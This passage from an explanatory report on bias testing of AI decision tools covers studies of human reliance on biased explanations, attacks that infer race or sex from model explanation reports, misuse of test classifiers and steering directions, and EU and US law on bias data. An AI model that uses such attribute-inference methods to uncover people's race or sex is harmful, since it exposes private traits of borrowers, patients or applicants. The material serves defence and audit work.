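Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some also learned which colleges were women's colleges. Among participants who could see explanations, predictions that women would repay rose by 7 to 10 points. But their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had seen neither an explanation nor a warning, so the warning mostly undid the harm from the explanation. One participant who knew about the bias still wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

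The 13-point drop may overstate how far participants adopted the bias. The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreeing with the model, so someone who noticed the bias and refused to choose would have counted as accepting it. They had also constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, and following the bias therefore slightly raised participants' accuracy.

In both experiments, seeing gender in an explanation made people distrust the model but did not make them good at correcting it. People acted on that distrust differently in the two experiments. One possible reason is that the highlighted words in the biographies were almost all gendered, while the loan explanations also showed income-related features that gave participants other grounds for rejecting a woman. Neither study used professional recruiters or loan officers, who might behave differently.

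A newer study reports better results, but its design makes them hard to trust. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates under three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the conditions varied between participants. The chart showed how unfair the AI was overall and which features contributed. The researchers generated both the advice and the charts artificially.

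They measured each participant's bias as the absolute difference in accuracy between Black and White candidates, or between men and women. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. When they decided alone, each group had only four candidates, so one lucky guess changes accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points, and even an unbiased person will usually show a gap. The last column of the table gives the estimated average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about the participants' actual accuracy.

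| Condition | Decisions | Racial gap | Gap between sexes | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | About 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | About 19 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | About 14 points |

Chance alone would produce nearly the same decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests otherwise. The chart also didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, and participants identified the group the AI was biased against only 60% of the time. A fair test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

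An employer who adds explanations to a CV screener should therefore compare the decisions recruiters make with and without the explanations. Asking recruiters whether the screener seems fair would not be enough, because people in the loan experiment could recognise unfairness and still make more biased decisions.

### Reading reliance and disparity together

When a tester finds both reliance and a gap, the reliance may not have caused the gap. Suppose the insurer multiplied Group B's spending by 1.3 instead of 2. The moderately ill people in Group B would count as having spent $5,200, and the rule would find all 160. If the insurer multiplied by 1.2, they would count as having spent $4,800, and the rule would still find only 90. In this second case the rule uses race, but the gap comes from the spending data, so removing race from the rule would not close it.

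Finding neither reliance on race nor a gap in accuracy between groups can also mislead a tester. The care-management score didn't use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a tester who checked only those two things would have approved it. The tester also needs a measure of patients' health needs, such as blood tests, that doesn't come from the model's target. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that explanations added to a finished model can't reliably show that it is fair when the tester can see only its inputs and outputs.

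| Does the model rely on the attribute? | Is there a gap between groups? | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model penalises one group, or it partly corrects for a gap with another cause | Reduce the reliance and measure the gap again; if the gap stays or grows, check the target and the data |
| Yes | No | The model corrects for a difference in the data, or opposite effects cancel out | Check whether the written statement allows this use, then look at individual decisions and smaller groups, such as applicants for each job |
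| No | Yes | The target means different things in different groups, the labels contain errors, one threshold doesn't suit everyone, or the groups differ in age or illness, as in the resampled chest X-rays | Compare people with the same need, then try a different target or threshold |
| No | No | The model may be fair, the test may be too small, or the measure of outcomes may share the model's bias | Check that the test can detect planted bias, and repeat the comparison with an independent measure of need |

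## Harms that the test itself can cause

To compare how a model treats different groups, a tester usually needs to know each person's gender or race. The tester can ask people, use old records, or train a classifier to guess. All three give the tester sensitive information about the people the test is meant to protect, and someone could steal or misuse it.

### Guessing race and sex from an explanation

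Suppose a lender stores a report for each applicant showing how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's score. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether a person's race or sex can be inferred from such reports. They trained neural networks on four datasets, of census incomes, criminal defendants in Florida, law students and credit card customers, and explained the predictions with four standard methods.

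An attacker who has data on people similar to the targets, including their race and sex, can run that data through the model, collect the explanations, and train a second model to predict race or sex from them. The attacker can then use the second model to guess the race or sex of anyone whose explanation they obtain.

The attack reached an average F1 score of 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex when both were among the model's inputs. It still reached 0.83 and 0.77 when the researchers withheld both columns.

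*F1* combines two measures. If the attacker is trying to identify White people, *precision* is the share of people labelled White who really are White, and *recall* is the share of White people whom the attacker labels White. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 score can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 people are White and the attacker labels everyone White. Precision is then 90%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.95, although the attacker has learned nothing about anyone.

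The groups in these datasets were often this unequal. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), a companion study of attacks that use only a model's outputs, gives the size of each group. The first row of the table shows the average F1, based on those sizes, for putting everyone in the larger group.

| What the attacker uses | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model outputs, race and sex withheld | 0.83 | 0.79 |
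| Explanations, race and sex withheld | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Model outputs, race and sex included | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanations, race and sex included | 0.92 | 0.88 |

When race and sex were withheld from the model, the attack scored no better than this simple guess. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations leak more than outputs, but their averages support this only when the model receives race and sex. The "race" column also includes the credit card data, where the attribute was age. Aalmoes and colleagues say they called it race for brevity.

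Some leakage also doesn't show up in F1. In the census data, when the model wasn't given sex, the attack's guesses that someone was male were right about 79% of the time, compared with 68% for labelling everyone male. When the model was given race, the attack on the Florida defendants was almost perfect, with an F1 between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with about 0.67 for guessing from group sizes.

Including the attribute makes such a difference because its entry in the explanation can reveal its value. Suppose a CV screener adds three points for men, and half the applicants are men. For a model like this, a common explanation method called *Shapley values* measures how much each input changes an applicant's score compared with the average applicant. Gender contributes +1.5 points for every man and −1.5 for every woman, so anyone who sees that entry knows the applicant's gender. *Towards integration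 of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists an attribute's influence on the output among the factors that help attackers infer it from an explanation. An explanation can therefore reveal most about a person when the model relies on their gender or race, which is also when a tester most needs the explanation.

If the screener instead ignores gender but penalises career breaks, the explanation may reveal a career break, which is more common among women. Someone who already has the CV learns little from the explanation. In the experiment with withheld columns, the attacker supplied the other inputs and could have guessed race or sex directly from them. Duddu and Boutet reply that each input had at most a tiny correlation with race or sex. But many weak clues together can reveal a group, as the concept scores for "clay" and "a mat" did for gender.

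Later research confirms the general risk but supports a more cautious reading of these scores. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, four of which try to recover private information about a person. They recommend comparing such attacks with guesses based on group sizes and proxies, and with the same attacks run without explanations.

One of the four studies, *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), recovered private inputs from explanations on three commercial platforms. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacker first sent their own queries to learn how inputs relate to explanations, and then needed only another customer's explanation report to recover that customer's inputs. The attack also worked on people who were not in the training data.

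The people most at risk are those whose reports reach someone who doesn't have the rest of their file. Someone who steals a report could learn the race of a borrower who had kept it private, and a report that shows an employee's recorded sex could reveal that the employee is transgender.

Technical defences only partly help. *Differential privacy* limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data, but it doesn't protect a new applicant's report. Switching off explanations doesn't stop an attacker who can query the model and generate their own. Noise added to an explanation may be too weak to stop the attack or so strong that the explanation is useless.

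Making the model fairer doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. If the model's outputs didn't differ between groups, no one could infer a person's group from them. But Aalmoes and colleagues tested two correction methods and found that their effect on leakage varied unpredictably with group sizes. An organisation should therefore treat explanation reports as sensitive records, limit who can read them, and delete them when no longer needed.

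### Tools that can also sort people

After a hospital runs the frozen-network test, someone could use the test's race classifier to label every patient in the archive, including those who declined to state their race. Similarly, if an employer subtracts a direction from a model's activations to reduce bias, someone could add that direction instead to push decisions against a group. Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment showed how strongly such a change can affect a model's answers.

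Other tests produce deliberately biased models. In shortcut testing, testers train some versions of a model to encode race more strongly. Testers also plant bias in other models to check their methods. If someone deployed one of these models by mistake, it could harm patients.

Even changing an attribute and comparing outputs can expose personal information. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) uses edited images to extract information about gender and racial appearance from image classifiers. In a face recogniser, for example, each class can be one person. If making the faces in a set of photographs look female raises the score for a particular name, the person with that name is probably a woman. An attacker could learn this without a photograph of her.

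How much danger a test adds depends on what people can already do without it. An employer who wants to sort CVs by ethnicity can already ask an ordinary language model, as the Singapore experiment showed, so publishing a race direction adds little danger. But radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so a classifier that can gives its owner a new ability. Hospitals therefore have more reason to keep such classifiers private than employers have to withhold a list of names.

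The tester should restrict access to the labels, classifiers and deliberately biased models, store them separately from the system that makes decisions, record who uses them, and delete them after the test.

Reporting only group totals also helps, provided the groups are large enough. If only one Black woman applied for a job, the average score for Black women is her score. The tester should set a minimum group size before producing any results.

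An organisation can also ask a trusted third party to hold the labels:

1. The employer gives each applicant a random code and sends the codes and interview decisions to an outside body.
2. Applicants tell that body their gender and race, using the same codes.
3. The body calculates interview rates for each group and sends back only those rates.

The outside body holds the labels without seeing the CVs, and gives the employer only totals. The employer could still find out someone's race by asking for overlapping totals. For example, if 31 of 200 applicants are Black, and the number falls to 30 when the employer leaves out one applicant, that applicant is Black. The outside body therefore has to refuse some requests, as well as keep its records secure.

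### Reassurance from a weak test

If a hospital announces that its model does not rely on race and the claim is wrong, doctors may stop looking for errors, and the hospital may tell patients who complain that it has already checked.

A claim that a model does not rely on gender or race can rest on weak evidence. A CV test that changes only the applicant's title, such as Mr or Ms, could miss a response to names, and audits that use different cues can disagree even about which group a model favours. A test on Black and White patients provides little evidence about Asian patients, and a small test can miss a serious effect. Duddu and Boutet note, citing earlier research, that explanations can misrepresent a model's biases. A developer can also tune explanations to hide those biases.

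Before relying on such a claim, a reader should ask for:

- the exact model version, prompt and settings, and confirmation that they match the system in use;
- the written statement of what would count as a fault, dated before the test;
- separate results for every cue and group, including the number of decisions that changed in each direction;
- the smallest effect the test could have detected, and whether it detected planted bias;
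- error rates for each group, using a measure of need or merit that the model's developer didn't choose;
- a repeat of the test by someone independent, on cases the developer hasn't seen.

The last request matters most when the developer ran the original test, because a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them.

A published claim should also be no broader than the test. An employer might write: "We changed 'Ms.' to 'Mr.' in 3,000 made-up CVs, and no interview decision changed. We did not test names, race or non-binary applicants." This statement is less impressive than "our screener is free from bias", but a job applicant can tell what it covers.

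### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing *special categories* of sensitive data unless an exception applies. These include data about racial or ethnic origin and health, so the article covers both a patient's race and their chest X-ray. Gender is not on the list. An employer still needs a lawful reason to record it, but doesn't need one of these exceptions.

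The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the *providers* of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. Article 4a also covers *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk. A hospital that buys an X-ray model can now use the exception itself.

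The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
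- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data.

The first condition affects which test to choose. An employer can swap names on made-up CVs without knowing any real applicant's race, so it would struggle to justify collecting race data for that test. But made-up CVs can't show how often the screener rejects qualified applicants from each group. Measuring that requires information about real people.

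Because Article 4a bans access by other parties, an employer that relies on it apparently can't give its race labels to an outside auditor, though this is less clear for a contractor working on the employer's behalf. The auditor can avoid the transfer by collecting the labels directly from applicants, but it then needs its own legal basis, such as explicit consent.

Under the deletion rule, a hospital that deletes its labels after correcting a model may need to collect them again when the developer releases an update.

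National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Europe's data-protection authorities recommended limiting such processing to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard but applies it to many more organisations.

Article 4a permits bias testing by deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't require it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendments delayed the high-risk duties for many systems until 2027 and 2028. For now, many companies are allowed to collect race data for bias testing but aren't required to do the testing.

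According to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the European Commission has also proposed a GDPR exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. Article 4a, by contrast, lets an organisation use such data deliberately to look for bias.

### What US health-care law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other traits in US health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to *patient care decision support tools*. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, but not tools for tasks such as scheduling.

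Under 45 CFR 92.210, a hospital must not discriminate through such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or the other listed traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The duty to identify risky tools concerns inputs that "measure" a trait such as race, sex or age. The old kidney formula clearly used such an input. A chest X-ray model with no race or sex field may fall outside this duty, although the ban on discrimination still applies to it. The model could therefore rely on race in the image without the hospital having a clear duty to check. The care-management score had no race input either, but it used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to examine it.

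In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule because they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. This regulation, Section 92.210, is not among the struck provisions listed in a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), which confirms that the other provisions remain in force. But transgender patients now have less protection than the 2024 rule promised if a tool disadvantages them because of their gender identity.

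Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the government's intentions unclear.

A second change concerns *disparate impact*, where a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced a final rule that ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that HHS issued the rule without first asking for public comment and that it took effect immediately. The Department of Justice (2025)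 had already made the same change to its own regulations.

Under the new rule, HHS would not treat a gap alone, like the one in the care-management score, as a violation of Title VI. It might still treat the gap as discrimination through a decision tool under Section 1557, but it is unclear from the wording of 92.210 whether unintended effects count.

### When the correction is unequal treatment

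A tester who finds a gap may want to correct it by treating the groups differently. The insurer in the previous section would be doing this if it doubled Group B's recorded spending.

In the United States, a formula that adds points by race carries a serious legal risk because it uses race intentionally, even if its purpose is to help. An April 2026 document in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's 2001 statement that Title VI "prohibits only intentional discrimination". Lucas (2026), in *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights*, quotes the director of the HHS civil rights office as saying that the department will not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

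Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic candidates. The city feared a lawsuit over disparate impact, but the Court held that it needed strong evidence that it would lose.

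A tester can often avoid this problem by using race to find the cause of a gap and then correcting that cause the same way for everyone. The table gives a rough guide to the risk under US law.

| Correction | Does a person's race affect their result? | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train the score to predict illness instead of cost | No | Lower, because there is a medical reason for the change |
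| Set a separate threshold for each X-ray view | No | Lower, for the same reason |
| Choose the candidate model with the smallest racial gap | Not directly | Uncertain, because race influenced the choice of model |
| Set a separate threshold for each racial group | Yes | High |

Some people would object even to the first correction if the hospital chose it because more Black patients would qualify. The hospital can answer that cost is a poor measure of illness for patients of any race. It should write down that reason before it changes the model.

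Avoiding race in the correction may leave some patients worse off. If a disease looks different in two groups and a single threshold misses more cases in one of them, separate thresholds might save lives. A hospital in that position needs legal advice and strong medical evidence. European law doesn't remove the dilemma either, because permission to use race data to correct bias doesn't extend to treating people differently by race.

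### Whether to collect the data

The main argument for collecting gender and race data is that some harms can't be detected without it. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score only because the hospital had recorded race. If a hospital refuses to collect the data, it can't find out who is harmed, even though a model can still infer race from a name or an X-ray. Refusing can also serve an organisation that wants to avoid learning about these harms.

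The preamble to the European Union regulation describes detecting and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination.

Labels can outlast the purpose for which people provided them. In the occupied Netherlands during the Second World War, population registers that recorded religion helped the German authorities find Jews. The officials who designed the registers could not control who would later use them. A hospital today can't be sure who will own its records in 20 years, or what a future government will demand.

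People may also reasonably doubt that sharing their data will benefit them. An employer might collect applicants' race data, find a gap between groups and do nothing. The applicants would then have taken a privacy risk for no benefit. Those with the most reason to fear misuse may refuse to answer, which makes the results less accurate for their group.

Guessing the labels with a classifier takes away people's choice and can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another group of the same size. If the classifier puts one in five people from each group in the other group, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the measured rates are 28% and 22%, so the gap appears to be 6 points instead of 10. The guesses will also be wrong for many people who don't fit the categories.

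For a CV screener, the employer should start with made-up applications, which put nobody's privacy at risk. If changing the title or name on these changes decisions, the employer can fix that without collecting anyone's race. It needs demographic labels for real applicants only to find problems that made-up applications can't show, such as the screener rejecting qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. Even then, it can ask only a sample of applicants, if the sample is large enough to detect the gap it cares about.

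The case for using labels is usually stronger for a hospital, because a missed disease can kill and many hospitals already hold the data. Testing with existing records adds less risk than creating new ones, provided that the hospital doesn't copy those records widely. Before either organisation starts, someone with the authority to change or withdraw the model should commit to acting on the result. Otherwise, the people who provide the data take all the risk and have little to gain.
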